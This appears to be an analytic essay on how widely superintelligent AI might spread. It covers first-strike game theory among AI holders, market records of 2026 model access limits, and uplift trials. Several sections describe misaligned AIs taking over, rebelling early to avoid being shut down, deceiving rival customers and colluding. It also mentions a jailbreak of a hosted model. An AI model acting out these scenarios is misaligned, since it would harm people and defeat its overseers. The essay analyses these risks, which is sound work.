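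Holders of superintelligent AIs need more trust in each other to keep the peace as their number grows. Suppose that striking is worth 5 to a holder whatever the others do, while refraining is worth 10 if everyone refrains and 0 if anyone strikes. Each holder thinks that each of the others will refrain with probability 0.95, independently. With N holders, refraining is then worth 10 × 0.95^(N − 1) on average. With 14 holders this is 5.13, so refraining is rational. With 15 it is 4.88, so they should all strike, even though each would prefer that everyone refrain.

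| Trust in each other holder | Largest group in which refraining is rational |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 95% | 14 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |

With a million holders, each would have to believe that any given other holder had less than about a one in 1.4 million chance of striking.

The size of the peaceful group depends heavily on the payoffs. If a strike is worth only 1, because a war would ruin even the winner, 45 holders can live in peace at 95% trust, but only three can if a strike is worth 9. The value of a strike probably also depends on what the others do, since a holder who strikes at the same moment as 14 others would probably do badly.

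If all 15 holders know these numbers, each can also work out that the others have reason to strike, and their 95% trust in each other falls to nearly zero. Holders in a group of 14 can work out that the others have reason to refrain, so one new buyer, or a rumour about an existing one, could start a war in a peaceful group.

Herd's label is wrong about most people's motives but may be right about the outcome in a large group. A few holders want to rule and would strike anyway, and the rest know that such people exist and strike out of fear. The two motives need different remedies, because a promise that everyone can check would reassure frightened holders but would not stop ambitious ones.

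### Hitting back

Herd says that people play this game only once because a successful attack leaves nobody to punish the attacker. Nuclear powers avoid this by hiding some of their missiles in submarines. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how much a country must value victory before a nuclear first strike is worthwhile:

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can fire, D is the damage from a nuclear war, and I is a loss the attacker suffers whether or not the strike succeeds. The harder it is to disarm the enemy, the more victory has to be worth to justify a strike. If I is 1 and D is 100, victory has to be worth about 12 when π is 90%, and 910 when π is 10%.

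The paper argues that an AGI race has no such protection, because the first country to get an aligned AGI would dominate the others completely and they could not retaliate. Waiting therefore doesn't make a country safer.

That seems plausible for a race to build the first system, but less plausible when many people already hold similar systems. In Herd's argument, the attacker wins by hiding factories and copies of the AI. A peaceful holder could also hide copies, with orders to retaliate, so an attacker could never be sure it had found them all.

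But automatic retaliation could start a war. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) tells a story in which two countries use AI to monitor each other's weapons and set it to annihilate the other side if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions and everybody dies. In a second version, people make the final decision, but the faulty system misinforms them and everybody still dies.

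An attacker also has to consider parties it hasn't noticed. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam 2026) models an agent that cares only about its own survival. It has found another agent nearby and can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither, but it can never be certain that it has found everyone. In one example, the other agent is sure to keep attacking. If no unseen party acts, an agent that strikes can expect to be alive at the start of 2.63 of three time steps, compared with 1.91 if it neither strikes nor collaborates. But an unseen party might punish an agent that strikes and help one that holds back, so striking is guaranteed to be the better choice only if the agent puts the chance of an unseen party acting at 44.5% or less. Over 200 later time steps, that limit falls to 3.9%.

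People with downloaded AIs would be in a similar position, since nobody has a complete list of who else has a copy. Dam's result means that an argument for striking first has to assume something about how these unseen parties would respond, unless the agent already knows that every other option would destroy it. The result isn't a general reason for restraint, because an unseen party might just as well reward a strike as punish it.

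### Harm without an attack

Critch is better known for stories in which nobody goes to war, such as the "production web". In it, technology companies sell software that helps managers make profitable decisions. The software works so well that managers let it do nearly all of their jobs, and companies that automate less fall behind. The automated companies start trading mostly with each other, in materials, construction, electricity and robots. They switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and regulators lose track of what the companies are doing.

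People are pleased at first, because goods are extremely cheap and the workers who lose their jobs get generous payments. The low prices also make it hard to take the companies to court, since courts applying American antitrust law look for harm to consumers. Board members become unsure whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time everyone realises that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies gradually use up the farmland, the drinking water and eventually the oxygen.

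Critch tells the story again with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and a third time with banks that automate to avoid falling behind. In the third version, some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies and their economies boom, so stricter countries have to follow. All three versions end the same way. Critch compares this to friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the one who left soon rejoins them, and it hardly matters who is in front. He thinks competitive pressure could keep an economy on course in the same way, so fixing or shutting down any single AI might not help, but reducing the pressure on all the companies at once might.

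Critics have asked why the companies would continue this way if their AIs served their shareholders, since the shareholders also need oxygen. An honest AI chief executive would presumably explain the problem to its board. Critch answers that the board would already have told the AI to act too quickly for such discussions, because rival boards had done the same. Each board would prefer that all the companies slow down, but the boards fail to reach an agreement.

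Critics also doubt that looking after people would cost a company much. Suppose one company reinvests everything and doubles in size every year, while a rival that starts at the same size spends 1% of its yearly output on people and grows by 99%. After a century, the first company is only about 65% larger than the rival. If the rival spends 10%, the first company ends up about 170 times larger. The objection is strong if people need only a small share of a rich economy, which seems likely in the long run. It is weaker for the early years, when the economy is smaller and people's needs take up more of it.

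The production web is probably the most relevant of these arguments to ordinary buyers, because it requires only that customers each let their AI do a little more to avoid losing business. Nobody has to want to kill people or have a superweapon. It is also hard to test, because it would look like a booming economy until the last stage.

### When the AIs have aims of their own

These arguments all assume that the AIs obey. A misaligned AI could compete on its own behalf, earning money and building up computing power. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) considers two rival misaligned AGIs. It conjectures, but does not prove, that one of them might turn on humans early to get ahead of the other, and everyone else would then have to react.

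Such an AI could rebel sooner because it can be replaced. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* (2025) points out that an AI that expects its developer to shut it down might attempt a takeover even with a small chance of success, since it would lose everything by waiting. Companies replace their models every few months, so the first AIs to rebel might be fairly weak. That would be lucky, because people could defeat them and learn from the experience.

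Steve Byrnes is more worried about early attacks. According to Herd, he focuses on uncontrolled AIs attacking without restraint, above all by setting off a full nuclear exchange, before people have had time to strengthen their computer networks and institutions. An AI that doesn't need living people has less reason than a human conqueror to avoid nuclear war. Herd considers such attacks less likely than his own scenario because he expects efforts to make AI follow instructions to mostly succeed.

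Rivals could also buy a misaligned AI without knowing it. Suppose two competing companies use the same model, whose goal is to get more computing power for itself. It could warn each company that the other was about to attack and recommend buying more computers, while appearing loyal to both.

Doubts about whether the AIs will obey also make peace harder in the assurance game. If each of the 14 holders is only 95% sure that each rival will refrain, and 95% sure that the rival's AI will obey, trust in each rival falls to about 90% and the largest peaceful group shrinks from 14 to 7.

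The worst case is probably that the AIs collude. Copies of one model might cooperate more easily with each other than with their many users. *AI could defeat all of us combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could still defeat humanity if they outnumbered people, gathered more resources and coordinated. In that case, selling AI to many people would not divide power, because the AIs would all be on the same side even though each customer would think they had their own.

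### Bargains, checks and defences

A superintelligent adviser would presumably warn of a coming disaster and suggest a deal to avoid it. Rendall and colleagues note that AGI might be less prone than people to the misjudgments that start wars, could help to monitor arms agreements, and might let countries make binding commitments. For example, two AIs might inspect each other's code and accept a change that left both unable to strike first, which two human generals cannot do. But a holder could present a harmless AI for inspection and hide another. Rendall and colleagues also recognise that binding commitments would help with coercion as well as cooperation, since a threat is more frightening if the person making it cannot back down.

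Katzke and Futerman put less faith in promises, at least between states, because no realistic promise changes a country's incentives when its survival is at stake. They prefer inspections, which don't have to be perfect. Each side needs only enough confidence to make restraint worthwhile, and satellites can see the enormous data centres that a superintelligence project would need. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

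Katzke and Futerman draw on a study of why arms control is rare, which found that an inspection thorough enough to prove that a country is complying with an agreement may also reveal secrets that threaten its security. They think this risk would be manageable for a few giant projects that are separate from the rest of the economy, but they call a treaty covering all AI development infeasible. Inspections would be harder with many buyers, because two governments can watch each other's data centres, but a million people with downloaded models could reassure each other only by letting somebody search their computers.

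Holders might also police each other. Tyre describes a network of AIs that all punish anyone who breaks a rule against destructive attacks. If punishment is certain, even an ambitious holder does better by supporting the network than by fighting it. The network requires that defence can win, that the best AI is not far ahead of the second best, and that the AIs do not collude. Under those conditions, having more holders would help, because an attacker would face more enemies.

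Herd debated this with the forum writer cousin_it. In *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey…* (2026), cousin_it argues that threatening the whole world would take ever more advanced technology, because everybody else's technology improves too. Someone else's AI could cure a virus from a basement laboratory, a police drone could shoot down an assassin's drone, and the National Security Agency's AI could stop a cyberattack. A government with a big AI would find nuclear weapons and asteroid strikes even easier to detect. He concedes that somebody might invent a basement machine that could hold the whole world to ransom, but thinks stronger AIs might foresee and prevent it.

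Herd replies that this is a bet on defence winning in every field. He also compares AI to a gun that can turn into a nuclear bomb. He thinks it is hard to give people an AI strong enough to protect them from powerful governments but too weak to build a better AI or a superweapon. Preventing people from building either would take surveillance of nearly all computing and manufacturing, and whoever ran it would hold the kind of power that wide distribution was meant to prevent.

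Cousin_it's examples are strongest where a defender can respond after an attack begins, which is harder with a virus than with a drone. But Herd has not shown that any particular weapon would beat a prepared world. Both offer only examples, so their disagreement depends on how confident one is about inventions that nobody has made yet.

### Power in a few hands

Having fewer holders could also be dangerous. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI strong enough to defeat foreign armies would also give whoever controlled it a decisive advantage over their own country. That would make a coup much easier, whether by a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment. A would-be dictator today needs soldiers who follow illegal orders. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes an extreme case in which one person commands millions of superintelligent systems that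 all help seize power. Katzke and Futerman suggest that the AI would need principles that override its operators' instructions, for the same reason that people want soldiers to refuse illegal orders.

A pivotal act would create this concentration on purpose. Critch argues in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* that the reasoning in favour of such plans is flawed and that planning one harms the institution that does it. If an AI company is known to be planning to shut down its rivals by force, those rivals and their governments have a reason to strike it first, so the plan could cause the war it was supposed to prevent.

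Cousin_it uses history to argue against having a few "overlords". Leopold II of Belgium was good to the Belgians, who had some power over him, and horrible to the Congolese, who had none. An AI-assisted ruler wouldn't need people's labour, but that might not protect them, just as it did not protect Native Americans from the early United States. He also points to the famines that killed millions in India under British rule and ended after independence. If several overlords compete, he expects those who care least about ordinary people to win, because helping people uses up resources.

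### The case for a single ruler

Herd defends the opposite view in an essay, *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. He accepts that power has usually corrupted people but blames the insecurity that came with it. Kings' advisers flattered them, and kings knew that if they lost power, their enemies might torture them and their families. Herd argues that someone with a loyal superintelligence and no rivals would have nothing to fear and could always find out the truth. He says secure power "purifies", because he thinks most people feel more goodwill than malice towards others and would gradually improve over decades or centuries of safety and honest advice.

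He also argues that most of the suffering under past dictators came from greed and incompetence. In the Soviet Union, a regional party chief promised Khrushchev three times as much meat and delivered it by slaughtering so many animals that he crippled later production. Leopold II brutalized the Congo through forced labor because he wanted its rubber. A ruler with a superintelligence would not make mistakes like the party chief's, would not need forced labor to get rubber, and could make everyone rich at almost no cost.

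Herd guesses that one person's rule would have a 90% to 99% chance of turning out well and a 1% to 10% chance of turning out very badly, for example because the ruler was a sadist. He would prefer a small cooperative group to a single ruler, and would like a group that answers to the public even more. He does not call any of these options safe, and would rather nobody built AGI until people understood it better. He also thinks that sharing today's open-weight models widely probably makes the world safer.

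Commenters are unconvinced. One argues that a motive other than sadism does not excuse harm. A man who robs people because he wants their money is still a robber, and a ruler with unlimited power would still have desires that could make other people suffer. Another doubts that comfort improves character, since people often grow because something is wrong with their lives, and asks readers to imagine a three-year-old who gets whatever they ask for and never faces difficulty. A third says that people who are physically safe still worry about what others think of them, so a dictator might control the culture to be admired. Herd agrees that this is a concern.

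Cousin_it's objection about advice is probably the most serious. In Herd's scenario, a ruler improves by listening to an honest AI, but rulers have always liked yes-men and could order an AI to be one. Herd replies that a ruler would have to ask for flattery deliberately and would remember having done so. That seems a weak safeguard if the ruler enjoys flattery.

Nobody has ever held secure, absolute power, so there is no direct evidence of how someone would use it. The people most likely to get it would have just won a ruthless competition, and Herd admits that such competition tends to favour bad people and make them worse. His figures are guesses, and even a 1% chance of a permanent, sadistic dictatorship is very bad.

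His comparison with wide distribution still has some merit. The danger from a single ruler comes mostly when somebody first gains the power, whereas in the N-buyers model the danger from a million holders recurs every year. A small yearly risk eventually adds up to more than a large one-time risk. But this holds only if the yearly risk does not fall as defences improve, and if the ruler never hands power to somebody worse.

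Herd says he would be undecided between the two dangers if misaligned AI were not also a concern. He prefers few holders because having more of them creates more chances for somebody to build an AI that nobody controls. Somebody who expected alignment to be easy could accept the rest of his argument and still prefer many holders. Cousin_it and Herd agree that it would be better to build no superintelligence, or one that acts on good values instead of obeying a particular person.

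Selling hosted access falls between the two. One commenter thinks the present arrangement works fairly well, because companies let nearly anyone use their AI but stop them from using it to make nuclear weapons. Customers could not easily order the AI to hide and improve itself, so Herd's war of all against all might never begin. But the seller could give that order, and so could a government or hacker that took control of the seller. The commenter therefore wants to make it much harder for anyone, including the company, to seize the AI, and to give the public more say over what it refuses to do.

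## Market records of who can buy the strongest models

Nearly anyone with a credit card can buy the strongest AI a developer is willing to sell, usually within weeks of its announcement. In 2025 the large developers generally put a new flagship model on sale the day they announced it. In 2026 they and the US government held back several models, mostly because the models had become very good at breaking into computers.

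| Model and date of announcement | Who could use it at first | When the public could buy it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 7 | About 50 organisations, later about 200 | Never, though a similar model with more safeguards went on sale nine weeks later |
| Claude Fable 5, June 9 | Everyone for three days, then nobody | Again from July 1, after 19 days offline |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 9 | Vetted partners | Never |
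| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 26 | About 20 customers | July 9, after 13 days |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, October 28 | Selected computer security teams | November 10, after 13 days |

### The restrictions of 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April but did not plan to put it on general sale. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. A criminal with the same model could have found such flaws before anyone fixed them. Anthropic therefore gave the model to defenders first, through a scheme called Project Glasswing. Its partners included Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, along with over 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software.

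An individual could not buy a place in Project Glasswing, because Anthropic chose organisations by how much depended on their software. When it added about 150 more in June, it estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect over 100 million people (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic promised the participants up to $100 million in free use.

A week later, Anthropic released one model as two products. Mythos 5 went to Glasswing partners, and Fable 5 went to the public with extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests and block the answers. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that they would miss fewer dangerous ones.

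Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and one other model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order would have left about 4% of the world's people eligible to use the models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

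The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Fable 5 had identified several software flaws for them and had written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company gave the same tasks to weaker models, many could find the flaws and every model it tested could write the code. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, reached a similar view after reviewing an analysis of Amazon's research. He told reporters that almost nobody in his industry believed the order had a factual basis, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

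Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. The government had already let some American organisations regain access to Mythos 5 on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). It was apparently more comfortable with known customers using Mythos 5, the less restricted version, than with strangers using Fable 5.

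OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on the same day. At the government's request, it limited the model to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argued that this should not become the normal procedure because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including defenders of computer systems. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that officials were choosing who got access company by company, without any law or process.

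The Commerce Department approved a public launch after its Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran more tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). An executive order from earlier in June had set up voluntary government vetting of up to 30 days before a release. The 13-day limit on GPT-5.6 Sol and the 19-day suspension of Fable 5 were both shorter than those 30 days.

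In October Google gave Gemini 4 Carbon first to a small group of teams that defend computer systems. The model scored 88.2% on a test of finding real software flaws (Constantin, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*). Google planned to widen access through its Fairwind Program, which has over 650 partners. That access is meant for organizations such as national cyber agencies and energy companies, and applicants must pass a background check (Cornelißen, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*). Two weeks later, Google opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Consumers need a Google subscription that starts at $100 a month (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*).

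The delay probably did ordinary buyers little harm, because they could still buy models that were nearly as good. Carbon scored 59 on a general index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57.

Limits on particular abilities have lasted much longer than limits on whole models. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic repeated the division between a public Fable and a restricted Mythos in September, and the company has kept it since. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model. They also have the same basic price, but vetted customers get permission to do more with the model. The difference is small for most work. On a test of scientific research, for example, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2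 scored 74.6%.

Security teams and life scientists can apply for access to the restricted abilities. No one else can legitimately buy them, however rich they are.

### Models that stay inside the company

Outsiders cannot apply to use a developer's unreleased models. The Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. These people say both companies have unreleased models that are far more powerful than anything they sell and have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely.

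Some employees think the problem can be fixed, and others want the companies to stop training new models. There is also a debate about whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared the executives would put profits first.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and that the company's responsibility starts in training. The spokesperson also said that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security.

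Mills's sources are anonymous, and alarmed employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter. But there is public evidence that the unreleased models are powerful. Using a model that no customer could buy, a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years.

Some people want AI companies to keep their most capable models internal and sell outsiders only products for fields such as science, mathematics and business. A hospital could then buy a drug design but could not give the system any other job. This would preserve many of the benefits of wide access and remove much of the danger from individual buyers. However, it would leave the companies' staff with far more power than anyone outside, and it would not stop a misaligned model from causing harm within a company.

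### What $100, $10,000 and $10 million buy

Developers charge by the token, a unit of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million tokens that the model reads and $40 per million that it writes. Rereading text the model has already processed costs only $0.20 per million tokens, which matters for agents because they reread the record of their work at every step.

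Converting these prices to an hourly cost requires knowing how fast an agent writes. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives a speed of 52.8 tokens per second for a related model, Claude Opus 5. If Fable 5.2 wrote continuously at that speed, it would produce about 190,000 tokens an hour, costing $7.60. If it also read 300,000 new tokens, for $2.40, and reread a 100,000-token record 100 times, for $2, the total would be $12 an hour.

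The same hour would cost $22.50 with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists at $10 and $50 per million tokens. It would cost $4.50 with GPT-6 Sol, at the rates on OpenAI's help pages.

| Budget | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 8 hours | 4 hours | 22 hours |
| $10,000 | 830 hours | 440 hours | 2,200 hours |
| $10 million | 830,000 hours | 440,000 hours | 2.2 million hours |

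With Fable 5.2, $100 runs an agent for roughly one working day, $10,000 runs one day and night for five weeks, and $10 million runs 95 agents for a year. These figures are rough because an agent that spent half its time waiting for programs to run would cost about half as much per hour, and the three models may not write at the same speed.

Subscribers can pay much less than the list price. *Fable 5 Goes Paid* (Park, 2026) reports that the programmer Simon Willison used $110.42 worth of Fable 5 in one day on a $100-a-month plan. Sellers can afford this only if most customers use less or if heavy users are rationed. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic let subscribers use at most half of their weekly allowance on it for the first week, then charged them by use. Google limits daily use of Carbon in its search engine.

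An agent can write more in an hour than many novelists do in a year, but the result may be useless, so an hour of its work is not equivalent to an hour of a person's. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which tests whether AI can complete real freelance projects, so a buyer who pays for a whole project may not get one that a client would accept.

### What more money changes

Rich and poor customers can buy the same public model, but the rich can buy more use of it, which matters most when a task needs many attempts. Suppose each attempt costs $100 and has a 1% chance of success. A buyer with $10,000 can make 100 attempts and has a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. A buyer with $10 million can make 100,000 attempts and is almost certain to succeed.

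Making many attempts at a problem works only if the attempts fail for different reasons and the buyer can recognise a success. If the model lacks a necessary ability, all the attempts may fail in the same way. A computer can easily check a mathematical proof, so making thousands of attempts at one is sensible, but nobody can test 100,000 drugs on patients.

Extra money increases a buyer's relative power more than their absolute power. In a lawsuit or a market, someone with 95 agents working all year will usually beat someone with one agent working for a day. But if eight hours of work were enough to design a cure or a weapon, a buyer with $100 could design one, and the richer buyer's other 829,992 hours would not change that.

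Customers with money or good connections can also get faster models. In June OpenAI planned a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that would write up to 750 tokens per second, about 14 times as fast as Opus 5. It limited the version to selected customers at first while it expanded its computing capacity. Anthropic charges twice the normal price for a fast version of Mythos 5.2. If two agents compete to find a software flaw or react to a rival's move, the faster one could win even if both use the same model.

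A shortage of chips would probably make access to a superintelligence much less equal. If it needed 100 times as much computing as Fable 5.2 and the price rose in proportion, an hour would cost $1,200. A customer with $100 could use it for five minutes, while one with $10 million could run a copy for most of a year.

The developer would also want the chips for its own research, which a superintelligence might be extremely good at. Each hour of the system's time it sold would take an hour away from that research, so it might sell little even if it had no worries about safety.

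### How quickly an ability becomes cheaper

Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $125 per million written tokens in April. By December it was selling a more capable successor, Mythos 5.2, for $40, or 68% less. If the price of a given ability kept falling at that rate, a job that cost $10,000 would cost $100 after about 32 months. But Anthropic may have set the first price unusually high because only a few large organisations could use the model.

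The fall in price is even steeper across companies. Fable 5.1 cost $50 per million written tokens in September and scored 56.3% on a software engineering test called FrontierSWE. Carbon scored 61.2% and cost $10 when it went on general sale ten weeks later. Google doubled that price on December 1, but the new price was still 60% below Fable 5.1's. The saving on a finished job may be smaller, since Carbon uses many tokens to explore a problem and check its work.

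The cost of a successful result can fall faster than the price per token. Fable 5.2 costs 20% less per token than Fable 5.1 and scored more than twice as high on the Remote Labor Index, where Fable 5.1 scored 17.9%. If both models use the same number of tokens per project, the cost per completed project fell by about 65%.

The best models have not become steadily cheaper. OpenAI charged $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol in June and $50 for GPT-6 Astra in September, though it later cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol to $20. A customer who always wants the newest top model may pay more each time, but someone who needs only a fixed level of ability, such as enough for a particular crime, can wait for the price to fall.

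### Models that anyone can download

A careful seller cannot stop another developer from giving a similar model away. Some people also sell copies of open-weight models that have been altered so they no longer refuse requests.

Anthropic's tests in June included Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which has made its K2 models available for download. Kimi could find the same flaws and write the same code that had led the government to act against Fable 5, so open-weight models were not behind on that task. But the task was easy, and Anthropic emphasised that the jailbreak had not reached the underlying model's strongest hacking abilities. The comparison is therefore little help in judging how far open-weight models trail on the hardest work.

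Anthropic forecast in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. That period began in December 2026. Only 80 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with it on one test of exploiting software flaws. But OpenAI has far more money than most developers of open-weight models, and it did not let anyone download Sol, so an equivalent that anyone could download for free would probably take longer.

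A delay of some months may give defenders enough time to repair the flaws that the first model finds. The same delay would be less reassuring with a superintelligence. If AI progress became much faster, a model six months behind the leader could be far weaker and still strong enough to cause a catastrophe.

Distillation can shorten the delay. A developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This doesn't require the stronger model's parameters, so even hosted access can help a weaker developer catch up. A company that sells a superintelligence to millions of people would have trouble telling which customers were collecting answers to train their own models. If it kept the system to itself, competitors would have no answers to learn from.

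Developers who use distillation still need chips to train a large model and to run it for many users. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, which makes both harder for Chinese developers, including those that release the leading open-weight models. Such controls could lengthen the delay before someone gives away a model comparable to the best ones on sale. They would also limit what people could do with a downloaded superintelligence, because running it takes chips too. But the controls become less effective if developers can get the same ability from fewer chips.

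### Whether a developer would sell a superintelligence

Competition is the main reason to expect companies to sell their strongest models. When three companies' models score within two points of each other, a company that withholds its best model loses customers to rivals almost at once. Anthropic has sold shares to the public, and its new shareholders presumably want it to grow. Anthropic and OpenAI pressed for wider access during the summer, and OpenAI got it within two weeks.

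Whether the public can buy a superintelligence may depend on the least cautious company that has one. Suppose five companies each have one, and each has an 80% chance of keeping it off the market. If they decide independently, there is about a 33% chance (0.8^5) that none sells and a 67% chance that at least one does. This is the unilateralist's curse, applied to companies instead of individuals. The companies' decisions would not be independent, though, because one release would put pressure on the others and a single government order could stop them all.

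A company with a long lead would be under less pressure to sell access to its strongest system. It could use the system to develop products, trade in markets or build a better AI, and might earn more from that than from subscriptions. It would also have reason to fear distillation, in which competitors train their own models on the system's outputs. The sales record is a poor guide to what such a company would do, because none of the sellers in 2026 had a long lead.

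A developer could compromise by selling a restricted version of its model, as Anthropic does with Fable. This works commercially because a hacking classifier can block a narrow set of requests and leave most of the model useful. Restricting a superintelligence this way would be harder, because persuasion, business strategy and AI research would all become dangerous if the system were good enough at them. Customers would want to buy exactly those abilities, so blocking them all would leave the seller with much less to sell.

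The June order showed that the government can take a hosted model away from hundreds of millions of people within hours, over what Anthropic considered a minor finding. Officials would probably act at least as quickly against a superintelligence that alarmed them. They might also want it for themselves, or let only citizens and approved companies use it. An order would be much less effective against a model people had already downloaded.

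If several companies reached superintelligence at about the same time and governments did not intervene, the record suggests that the public could soon buy a restricted version. By then, the companies' employees would probably have been using a stronger version for months. A major developer would be less likely to sell unrestricted access to everyone who could pay. The danger from unrestricted public use would then come mainly from jailbreaks, theft and the release of a comparable open-weight model.

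## Controlled experiments on how much AI adds to one person's abilities

Measuring uplift requires a control group of people who attempt the same task without AI. In one laboratory trial, 69% of beginners who had AI learned to keep human cells alive and growing, compared with 55% of beginners who had only the internet. The best estimate of the AI's effect is therefore about 14 percentage points, and some of that may have been luck.

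Researchers also have to assign the AI at random, because people who choose to use it may already be more skilled or more determined. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed a student who used an AI agent to attempt exercises from a national hacking contest, and compared her with 29 people who had tried the same exercises. She was new to hacking but had about six years' experience with computer systems. Nobody knows how she would have done without the agent, so her results can't show how much it added.

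### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial of this kind, which the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. They gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some safeguards switched off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Each participant worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on harmless tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

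AI made no detectable difference to the main result. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%).

So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and outside forecasters had also expected more success. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

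There were signs of a smaller benefit. AI users did better on four of the five individual tasks, and they mastered cell culture about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have more than doubled the success rate or lowered it. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which is another reason for caution.

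AI users also tended to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of AI users than of the control group completed the step. An attacker couldn't use a half-finished virus, but could keep working past the study's eight-week limit.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, those with AI came to think less of it, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Using AI more did not predict success at cell culture, and 40% of AI users never uploaded a photograph to the model.

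The trial was easier than a real project in that Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which a lone criminal would have to find. But participants could not ask anyone for help, even on an internet forum, or study at home, which made it harder. One of the trial's authors, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR, adds that many people may have been slow to learn how to use the models well. He also reports that the trial cost $1.9 million and that four new frontier models came out while it was running, so the models tested were out of date by the time the results were published.

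A smaller experiment at Los Alamos National Laboratory gave a more hopeful but even less certain result. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Three of the five with AI succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck. In preliminary sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button that their machines didn't have.

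### Novices at a computer

AI helps novices much more when they can do the whole task on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* is a study of 57 novices by Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) for the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Ten with no scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between having AI and only the internet. The other 47, who could program, worked on longer design and coding problems, each under just one of these conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

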